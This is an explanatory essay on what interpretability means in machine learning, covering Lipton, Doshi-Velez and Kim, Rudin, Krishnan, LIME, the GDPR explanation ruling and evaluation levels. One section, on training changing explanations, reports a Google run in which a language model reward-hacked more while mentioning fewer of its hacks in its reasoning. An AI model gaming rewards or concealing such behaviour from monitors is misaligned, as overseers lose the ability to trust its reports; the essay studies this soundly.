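# Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim on what interpretability means and how to test it

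## Why people ask for models they can understand

Interpretability in machine learning concerns how well people can understand the models that computers learn from data. Most of the debate is about supervised learning. An engineer collects many examples that pair an input with its correct output, such as a CT scan and a record of whether the patient had cancer, and runs a training algorithm that builds a model from them. The model then predicts outputs for new inputs. The engineer holds back some of the examples from training and tests the model on them. The share it gets right, called test accuracy, is the usual measure of success.

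A model can perform well even when people cannot say how it works. A large neural network turns an input into an output through many small numerical operations. Engineers can inspect each one and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. They usually contrast it with simpler models such as logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

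### Two papers on a loosely used word

Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. The paper grew out of *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post Lipton wrote for the website KDnuggets in 2015. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim circulated *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* as a preprint in 2017, and the magazine *Communications of the ACM* printed a revised version of Lipton's paper in 2018.

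Both papers respond to researchers who called their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined. Doshi-Velez and Kim described some researchers who showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable, and others who declared a whole class of models interpretable and then optimised within it. They granted that such judgements are reasonable as a first check, but these judgements give no way to compare, say, a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

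Lipton concludes that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, including transparency (how the model works) and post-hoc explanation (what else one can learn from the model after training), and wants authors to state which they mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim instead adopt a single working definition, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and ask how researchers could test for it.

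### What people want when they ask

Lipton argues that people who know a model's test accuracy and still ask for an interpretation must want something that accuracy doesn't measure. Anyone can compute accuracy from a model's predictions and the correct answers, however opaque the model is. He concludes that people ask for interpretations when the formal training objective differs from what they need from the model in use. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics and legality as a function for a computer to maximise. The data can also cause a mismatch. In an example from the 2018 *Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs, so a classifier learns to label everything orange a basketball. Test photographs from the same set will not expose the mistake.

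Lipton sorts what people want from interpretable models into five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Trust has several meanings. It can mean confidence that a model will perform well, in which case a good test score is enough and interpretability is unnecessary. It can also mean feeling more at ease with a model one understands, whether or not the understanding serves any purpose. A third meaning is confidence that the model will serve the real objective where this differs from the training objective. A police department may trust a crime forecast to be accurate but not to account for racial bias in past records, or for its own effect of sending more officers to neighbourhoods that already have many. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters where the model makes mistakes. If it errs only where people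 err too, handing over control is not expected to make results worse. If it fails on cases that people find easy, somebody should keep supervising it.

These requests call for different evidence. A questionnaire can show whether users feel at ease with a model, and comparing how many errors people and the model make can help decide whether to hand over control. Neither requires looking inside the model. The worry about police records is harder to settle by counting errors, because the records themselves are in doubt.

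Lipton's remaining aims are more concrete. Causality is the hope that a model will point to causes, as when a regression links thalidomide to birth defects. An unobserved factor could always explain such an association, but it gives scientists a hypothesis to test. Transferability is a model's capacity to keep working when conditions change, including when people change them on purpose. For example, borrowers can improve their scores from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Informativeness means giving a human decision-maker more than a prediction. A doctoral student who asks where to submit a paper learns little from just the name of a conference, and a doctor may get more from a diagnosis that comes with similar past cases. Fairness is a concern because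 courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and an accuracy figure offers little assurance that those predictions do not discriminate by race.

### The pneumonia model

Lipton also mentions, in discussing transferability, a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, gives the original account, which is more complicated than this short version.

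In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) Another system was less accurate but learned rules that people could read, and researchers saw that one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in the records did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

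The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would make them look safe too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because anyone could find the weight for asthma and change its sign.

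So nobody in this case caught an error by looking inside an opaque model. But the case illustrates the weakness of test accuracy well. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the asthma pattern improved the model's predictions on them. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called a later pneumonia model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

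Caruana and colleagues also wanted to know whether a readable model has to be less accurate. Using the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, they built a model that adds up separate risk scores for 46 features and ten pairs of features, so that a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with apparent benefits from chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the 1990s study had not noticed. The team suspected that early and aggressive care explained these benefits too, but had not yet confirmed it.

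### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim give an explanation close to Lipton's. They argue that people need interpretability when the formal problem is incomplete. It leaves out part of the goal or the risk, so nobody can optimise for that part or score it. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Several sensors may give only a rough position for a missile, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. When the problem statement omits something, the result is a bias of unknown size. In the pneumonia case, records from more patients would have reduced the uncertainty about the asthma effect, but only by confirming the misleading pattern.

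They offer five scenarios:

- **Scientific understanding.** Researchers want knowledge, and nobody can state completely what knowledge is.
- **Safety.** Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system may fail.
- **Ethics.** A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or designers may guard against the biases they thought of and miss another. Word embeddings, which represent words as numbers learned from text, turned out to carry gender bias that nobody had intended.
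- **Mismatched objectives.** The algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal, for instance cholesterol control with no regard to whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- **Trade-offs.** Two goals such as privacy and prediction quality may each have an exact definition and still conflict in ways that people must resolve case by case.

The cholesterol scenario is Lipton's mismatch under another name. The trade-offs stretch the term somewhat, since there the gap lies between the goals.

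Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so well that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. But somebody has to judge whether one of these conditions holds, and they describe in their own ethics scenario how such a judgement goes wrong. For example, an ad server may look harmless to someone who hasn't considered who gets to see the job adverts.

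Incompleteness is a reason to think an explanation might help, but it is not evidence that one does. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one of the ways to make the effects of incompleteness visible, and they note that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had formal definitions. To expose a fault, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output. The reader also has to know enough to see that something is wrong, and somebody has to be able to act on the discovery. The asthma rule was an unusually favourable case, because the rule was itself a working part of the model, any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, and deleting a rule is easy. In their second study, on hospital readmissions, Caruana and colleagues had 3,956 features, and they looked at the model's predictions for three patients instead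 of going through the full model. That approach finds only the faults that affect those patients.

The title of Lipton's short symposium paper *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) is a complaint that engineers attribute to physicians, but he remarked that few of those engineers had asked doctors what they would accept. Some demands are beyond any technique. If people insist that lending software understand what a loan is, no explanation of a supervised model can satisfy them. Switching to a linear model would not help, because linear models also cannot tell an essential correlation from a spurious one. Lipton was just as impatient with people who dismiss the demand for interpretability because humans cannot explain themselves. He observed that nearly all of them still ask other people for reasons.

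### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan challenged the widespread agreement that there is a black box problem and that it matters. Building on Lipton's complaint, she argued that if "interpretability" has no precise meaning, nobody can judge whether some technical feature of a model supplies it. She also argued that people mostly want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that they shut out other solutions when they treat it as the problem to solve. Buijsman (2026) summarises her alternatives in *Accuracy is not all you need!*. A sufficiently reliable process justifies people in relying on it, whether or not they can explain it. To detect discrimination, they need only see how outcomes are distributed, and methods for correcting bias do not require an explainable model. However,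 Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan as saying that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

Auditing outcomes does not fully answer the claim that nobody can list every failure in advance. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, and the outcomes have to mean what they seem to mean. An auditor of the pneumonia models who did think of asthmatics would have found that their low predicted risk matched the records, because those patients really had died less often, and would have judged the model reliable on past cases. This is a serious difficulty for the view that reliability and outcome statistics are enough, at least where the data come from settings where people were already acting on the risk.

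A defender of Krishnan can answer that an engineer could have changed the asthma entry in a patient's record, run the neural network again and watched the predicted risk fall. With 46 features, the engineer could have tested each one this way without reading the network's internals. Many researchers would call the result of such a probe a post-hoc explanation, so the dispute is partly about the word, which rather supports her first complaint. The argument from unlisted failures justifies searching for surprises, but it does not justify favoring explanations over probes, clinical trials or monitoring after release.

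Buijsman objects on other grounds. He argues that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person makes the final decision. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without advice, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. This suggests that a model's accuracy is not all that matters, but the experiment as he describes it does not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman also concedes that current explanations typically fall short of the goals people set for them. He would let people use opaque systems to support their decisions, but would require that they be able to explain the final decision.

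One can accept Krishnan's point about ends and still use explanation as a tool. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) proposes that researchers first decide what needs explaining, to whom and why, and then choose a method based on the answers.

### Explanations for contesting a decision

People turned down by an automated system have a fairly clear reason to want an explanation, which is to challenge the decision. Both papers cite a European "right to explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, though Lipton noted in 2017 that scholars were still arguing about whether the law contained such a right. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave it as a reason for urgency. Lipton wrote that a useful explanation must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions and offer some natural way to contest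 those propositions and modify the decision if they turn out false. He found little published work on interpretability that addressed contestability, and he left open how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

The EU's highest court has since held that it does. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet automatically scored her as a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

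In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read the GDPR as giving people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation". The Court derived this from the right to contest such decisions, which people cannot properly use if they do not know the reasons. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex, concisely and clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot rule out access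 in all such cases.

The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in dealing with the customer, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The right probably would not cover the decision of a doctor who treats a model's output as one consideration among several.

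The ruling partly meets Lipton's conditions. "With a higher income you would have been accepted" is falsifiable, and the GDPR entitles the customer to have a human look at her case and to contest the result. It is less certain that she could find out if the statement were false. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the firm's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposals. It required the explanation to describe what the firm actually did, but a customer who suspects otherwise will probably have to persuade a regulator or a judge to check for her.

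## Transparency and post-hoc explanation in Lipton's account

In Lipton's terms, the expert who wanted Dun & Bradstreet's formula was asking for transparency. The Court of Justice thought it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. This would be a post-hoc explanation, which doesn't have to show how the model works. Lipton divides transparency into three kinds, one for the whole model, one for its parts and one for its training algorithm. A model can have one kind without the others.

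### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. This fits the common view that sparse linear models are easier to understand than dense ones. Lasso regression, for example, penalises large weights in a way that sets many weights to exactly zero, so a person can ignore the corresponding features.

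Lipton points out that a large model can need only a few steps to make one prediction. A full binary decision tree of depth 10 has 1,023 yes-or-no questions and 1,024 final answers, but any one case passes through only ten questions. A patient can easily check the path that led to her own prediction, but a regulator who wants to know how the tree treats different kinds of patients has to read all of it. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's size and the other on the computation needed for a prediction.

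What counts as a reasonable time to simulate a model is subjective, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition leave room for disagreement over only a few orders of magnitude. A model is therefore not simulatable just because it belongs to a particular family. A linear model with 10,000 features needs 10,000 multiplications for one prediction, while a neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has only 11 parameters, and someone with a pencil could run it in a minute or two. This comparison proves the point but gives little help to anyone choosing a model, because nobody uses an 11-parameter network for the problems that networks are good at.

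### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and the weight of a feature in a linear model might represent how strongly the feature is associated with the outcome. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features aren't decomposable.

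Lipton warns that weights can look more meaningful than they are. In his example, the association between flu vaccination and flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Group | Vaccinated people who fall ill | Unvaccinated people who fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
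| Young | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in each age group, yet vaccinated people fall ill more often overall because most of them are old, and old people have a higher risk. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature would give vaccination a weight of about +0.17, which raises the predicted risk. Adding a feature for old age would change that weight to about −0.8.

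Both models summarise the data correctly, and anyone can describe the models' weights in words. But the first would badly mislead a person deciding whether to get vaccinated. The asthma weight in the pneumonia model was misleading for a similar reason, because the model's features did not include intensive care.

### Algorithmic transparency

The third notion concerns the training procedure. In a linear model, the error plotted against the weights forms a bowl, and training moves down to the bottom. Under mild conditions, such as no feature being an exact combination of others, there is a single best set of weights. Engineers can prove that training will reach it even on data they have not seen, which is reassuring for a system that retrains itself automatically. The error surface of a deep network has many hollows, and training runs that start from different random weights usually end in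 different places. Lipton wrote that the methods for training deep networks were powerful, but that researchers did not understand how they worked and could not guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

A convergence proof gives little information about what the model has learned. For example, a proof that the logistic regression in the pneumonia study converges would not have exposed the asthma pattern. Lipton also remarks that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

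### Four forms of post-hoc explanation

Lipton argues that if people are interpretable at all, it is because they can explain themselves afterwards, and that the process that produces a decision may be separate from the one that produces the explanation. Post-hoc methods are attractive in practice because they let engineers keep an opaque model and its accuracy. Lipton describes four common forms: text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example.

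Lipton's first example of a text explanation is a system by Krening and colleagues, in which one model learns to choose actions and a second learns to put the strategy into words. The second model trains on explanations from human players, so its sentences may sound right without describing what the first model did. McAuley and Leskovec tied the text more closely to the prediction. Their recommender system predicts ratings from numbers it learns for each user and product, and it also fits those numbers to the words of product reviews. It can then explain a recommendation using the words linked to the numbers on which the user and product match.

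Visualisations give a rough impression of what a network has learned. One technique, t-SNE, draws a two-dimensional map on which examples with similar internal representations tend to lie close together. Mordvintsev and colleagues altered a picture step by step to strengthen the response of chosen units in an image classifier. Dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included many animals. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed how much detail remains even at a network's sixth layer by reconstructing pictures from its internal representations.

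To explain a prediction by example, an engineer finds the cases whose representations inside the model are closest to that of the new case. A doctor might learn that a tumour resembles certain malignant ones. This form of explanation is familiar to doctors, who justify treatments with case studies. However, a list of similar cases does not show why the model represents them similarly. The scans might share a type of tissue, or they might come from the same machine.

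In the 2018 version of his paper, Lipton criticised the literature on text explanations for avoiding the question of what makes an explanation correct, sometimes by asking people which explanation they preferred. He found no rigorous standard for visualisations either. Preference is a poor substitute because people who cannot follow the model cannot tell a faithful explanation from one that merely sounds good.

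### Saliency maps and LIME

Local explanations describe how a model behaves near a single input. The usual saliency map for an image comes from a network's gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for the class in question and xᵢ is one pixel of the image x, the map gives that pixel the value

Mᵢ(x) = |∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ|

The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes very slightly. In a linear model, where S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the derivative is the weight wᵢ for every image, so one map describes the whole model. In a network, the derivative depends on the image, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. The derivative can also be small for pixels that matter. If a picture contains so much evidence of a dog that the score has levelled off, small changes to the dog barely affect the score,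 and the dog hardly shows up on the map.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in 2016. It needs only the outputs of a model f. To explain the prediction for an image x, the program divides the image into patches called superpixels, makes many copies with random patches blanked out, and runs f on each copy z. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

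Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies, and π(z) gives more weight to those close to the original. A common choice for π(z) is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the number of patches g uses. The result is usually a sparse linear model whose largest weights mark the patches that mattered most.

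Lipton found it strange that people more often use LIME on models with gradients, when its advantage is that it works on models without them. In those cases he thought it unclear what LIME provides "besides a noisy estimate of the gradient". A fair reply is that blanking out a patch is a large change, so LIME can detect the dog that a saliency map misses. But this doesn't address his other complaint, that the explanation depends on how the program draws the patches and how wide a neighbourhood it uses, and that without a defined objective nobody can say which settings are correct. An engineer can measure how closely g matches f on the altered copies, but a good match there concerns pictures with holes in them, which the network may never be given in use.

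### Linear models and deep networks

These distinctions undermine the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models clearly have more algorithmic transparency. Simulatability depends on size, as the example with 10,000 features shows. As for decomposability, linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, which usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs. Lipton cites his own work with Kale and Wetzel on clinical time series, in which linear models approached the performance of recurrent neural networks only by sacrificing decomposability. He therefore argues that choosing between linear and deep models often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

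Lipton is generous to deep networks when he treats their use of raw inputs as an advantage in decomposability. His definition requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, and raw inputs satisfy only the first part. A weight in the middle of a large network usually has no such meaning. His conclusion that linear models are not *strictly* more interpretable still holds, because it requires only that some linear models are harder to simulate than some networks. He adds that networks have an advantage for some post-hoc methods, because they learn rich representations that people can visualise or search for similar cases. He also grants that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, though he sees no theoretical reason why they must.

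Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. Authors can show a form of transparency directly, for example by counting parameters or proving convergence. For a post-hoc method, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. This would clear up much of the confusion, but readers could still misinterpret a transparent model. The flu model with one feature has all three kinds of transparency, yet a reader could conclude from it that vaccines cause flu.

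### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Lipton also advises caution about giving up predictive power for transparency, because the demand for transparency may be only "a concession to institutional biases against new methods". A hospital that insists on models its doctors can follow may win their trust sooner but improve health care less. He adds that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match human abilities on complex tasks.

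In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against relying on post-hoc explanations of opaque models. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in places, and users may not know where. She also showed that saliency maps for one photograph of a dog looked almost the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Such maps show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them.

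Rudin also denied that transparency generally reduces accuracy, at least for records with meaningful features. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. On data from Florida, a short list of rules predicted re-arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS did. The rules predict re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

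Lipton's warning applies only where transparency reduces predictive power, so it does not conflict with that rule. Lipton and Rudin disagree about how often that happens and what to do when it does. The pneumonia research supports both. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues' readable model slightly outperformed random forests, as Rudin would expect. But the researchers of the 1990s had no such model, and they gave up a good deal of accuracy when they chose logistic regression. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more effort and expertise to build.

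Her position is harder to defend for images. Her group has built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and show the user the matches. Nobody could work through such a network by hand, so anyone who calls it interpretable needs to say in which sense, as Lipton asks.

Accuracy measured on past records may exaggerate an opaque model's advantage, because part of its lead could come from patterns like the asthma one, which engineers would remove if they could see them. This strengthens Rudin's case in medicine and criminal justice, where earlier decisions shaped the records. Lipton's warning matters more where a trial shows that patients do better when their doctors use the opaque model.

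### When training changes the explanation

Lipton was wary of post-hoc explanations too, especially those optimised to satisfy an audience. Such explanations may be plausible but misleading, intentionally or not. He compared this to college admissions and hiring, where journalists and social scientists had found that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

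In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an accident at Google that bears on this warning. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. During training, a model may engage in reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In the training run they describe, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning.

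The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

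The case doesn't match Lipton's description exactly. He had in mind explanations of a finished prediction, but this model writes its reasoning before the answer, and the reasoning may help produce the answer. The reasoning also became misleading by leaving out some of the hacks, and it still mentioned almost two thirds of them at the end of the run. The run was small and not part of any production model, but it is good evidence for the less obvious part of Lipton's warning, that training can make an explanation less faithful without anyone intending it. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

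### Where mechanistic interpretability fits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Some early researchers inspected single neurons by hand and found ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Later work looked for circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out an understandable procedure. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

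Mechanistic interpretability falls on both sides of Lipton's division between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Its practitioners usually start with a trained network that nobody designed to be readable, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places it among attempts to interpret black boxes. But its practitioners also want to know how the model works, which Lipton treats as a question about transparency, and their search for meaningful parts is a search for what he calls decomposability. In the 2016 version of his paper, Lipton called the division useful but "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques try to uncover the significance of parameters, an aim he had classed under transparency. The 2018 version omits this remark. The overlap arises because the division combines the question of whether a model was readable from the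 start with the question of whether an explanation describes its mechanism.

Mechanistic researchers can also partly answer Lipton's complaint about correctness by disabling or altering a component and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. But his question about LIME's settings applies here too. Williams and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder yields more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's choices, and that researchers lack a principled way to decide between the results. Many treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one true set. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and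 intervention for a given purpose. On that view, mechanistic researchers have to say what their explanations are for, as Lipton asked of people who offer post-hoc explanations.

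## Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation

Once researchers have said what an explanation is for, they can test whether it serves that purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim divide these tests into three levels, according to who takes part and how close the task is to real use. They borrow the convention from the rest of machine learning that evidence should match the claim. For example, someone who builds a program to classify stars should show that it classifies them correctly, and someone who proposes a general learning method should show that it works on a range of standard datasets.

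One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is a decision tree of depth less than 4 that helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven yes-or-no questions, perhaps about fever, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and a doctor would answer at most three of them for any one patient. Researchers could test such a tree at all three levels of evaluation.

### Application-grounded evaluation

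At this level the intended users do the actual job. Some doctors would diagnose patients with the tree and others without it, and the researchers would compare how many patients each group diagnosed correctly. In other applications, the researchers might count the errors people find or the new facts they discover. If doctors cannot spare enough time, they can do a shorter or partial version of the task, such as reading a set of old records.

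Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is important to compare a system's explanations with ones that people write. Suppose that doctors identify 70% of patients unaided, 75% with the tree and 85% with a short note from an experienced colleague. The tree helps, but the higher score with the note suggests that a much better explanation is possible. A fourth group should see only the tree's prediction, without its questions, because the prediction alone might account for the five-point gain.

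These studies take up experts' time and need careful design, but they give direct evidence that the tree helps, though only with this task and for doctors like these. It might not help a triage nurse who has two minutes per patient.

### Human-grounded evaluation

Researchers can also simplify the task while keeping its essence, so that laypeople can do it. Laypeople are cheaper and easier to recruit, and an experimenter can control conditions that a hospital cannot, such as how long each person has to read. With no patients to diagnose, the researchers need something else to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a measure that depends only on the quality of the explanation. It should not matter whether the explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of an opaque one, or whether the model's prediction is correct. They suggest three tasks:

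- Forced choice: participants see two explanations, such as the tree and a list of weighted symptoms, and pick the better one.
- Forward simulation: participants get the tree and a patient's measurements, and predict the tree's output.
- Counterfactual simulation: participants also get the output, say "pneumonia", and work out what would have to change for the tree to output "no pneumonia".

Forced choice measures only which explanation people prefer, which is weak evidence of quality. The simulation tests have right answers, but they need a control group that does not see the explanation. Someone guessing between two equally common outputs is right half the time, and someone with medical training could often predict what a sensible tree would output without seeing it.

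Even a perfect score shows only that people can follow the explanation. If the tree contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, a layperson who applied it would score higher than a doctor who refused to. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, distinguish intrinsic tasks, which people can do with the explanation alone, from extrinsic tasks, which also require knowledge of the world, such as noticing that a system is about to make a mistake. They accept that people ultimately care about extrinsic tasks, but intrinsic tasks are much easier to control.

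Some researchers use "simulatability" for scores on simulation tests, as *From outputs to insights*, a survey of explanations for text classifiers, does. This is easily confused with Lipton's term, which describes a model. A simulation test scores a person's predictions, and people can predict well without working through the model's calculation. In an experiment reported in *GANterfactual*, non-experts predicted whether an image classifier would label each of 12 chest X-rays as pneumonia. None of them could have worked through the classifier by hand, but they did significantly better with X-rays altered to change the classifier's answer than with saliency maps. The classifier depended heavily on how cloudy parts of the lungs looked, and the altered images made the cloudiness visibly stronger or weaker, while the maps only marked where to look. When the explanation is the whole model, as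 with the small tree, a simulation test also measures simulatability in Lipton's sense.

### Functionally-grounded evaluation

The easiest tests to run involve no people. Researchers choose a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of questions in a decision tree, and compare methods on that. For example, they might show that a new algorithm's seven-question tree is as accurate as an older algorithm's fifteen-question tree. A computer can repeat the comparison on hundreds of datasets, and researchers don't need approval for an experiment on human subjects. But the comparison doesn't test whether the shorter tree helps anyone.

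Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. For example, if laypeople simulate seven-question trees more accurately than fifteen-question ones, the number of questions is a reasonable proxy for laypeople's simulation scores, at least between seven and fifteen. It is a proxy for better diagnoses only if simulation scores also track how well doctors diagnose with the tree, which requires a separate test.

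The level of evaluation a researcher needs depends on the claim. The proxy is enough if the researcher claims only to find shorter trees, but a researcher who claims to help doctors should test the tree with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim want the three levels to inform one another. Real applications should determine which simplified tasks are worth running, and results from tests with people should determine which proxies engineers optimise. To find the connections, they imagine a large matrix in which each row is a real task, each column is a method of explanation, and each cell records how well people do the task with that method. The pneumonia tree fills one cell. An algorithm could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the results, as a film website predicts ratings from viewers' shared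 tastes.

In the simplest version, each task i has one number tᵢ, each method j has one number mⱼ, and the predicted improvement is their product, tᵢ × mⱼ. Suppose that researchers have filled three of four cells:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Task 2 | 3 points | not yet tested |

B is twice as good as A on task 1, so a one-factor model predicts that B is also twice as good on task 2, which gives 6 points. If the prediction is reliable, nobody has to run the fourth study.

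A model with two factors adds two such products together and can give a very different answer. For example, task 1 might depend only on how quickly people can read an explanation, and task 2 only on how much useful detail it contains. If B is quick to read but has no useful detail, it will improve task 2 by 0 points. Both models fit the three known results perfectly, so researchers need to fill many more cells to choose between them.

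Each cell in the matrix of tasks and methods requires a study in a real application, so ten tasks and ten methods would require a hundred studies, many of them with experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose shared repositories of test problems, such as clinical cases in which the doctor knows things that are missing from the patient's record, or loan cases in which a lawyer looks for discrimination. Experts would have to agree to work on these problems. The algorithm would return its factors as unlabelled columns of numbers, and researchers would have to guess what each column means and check the guess.

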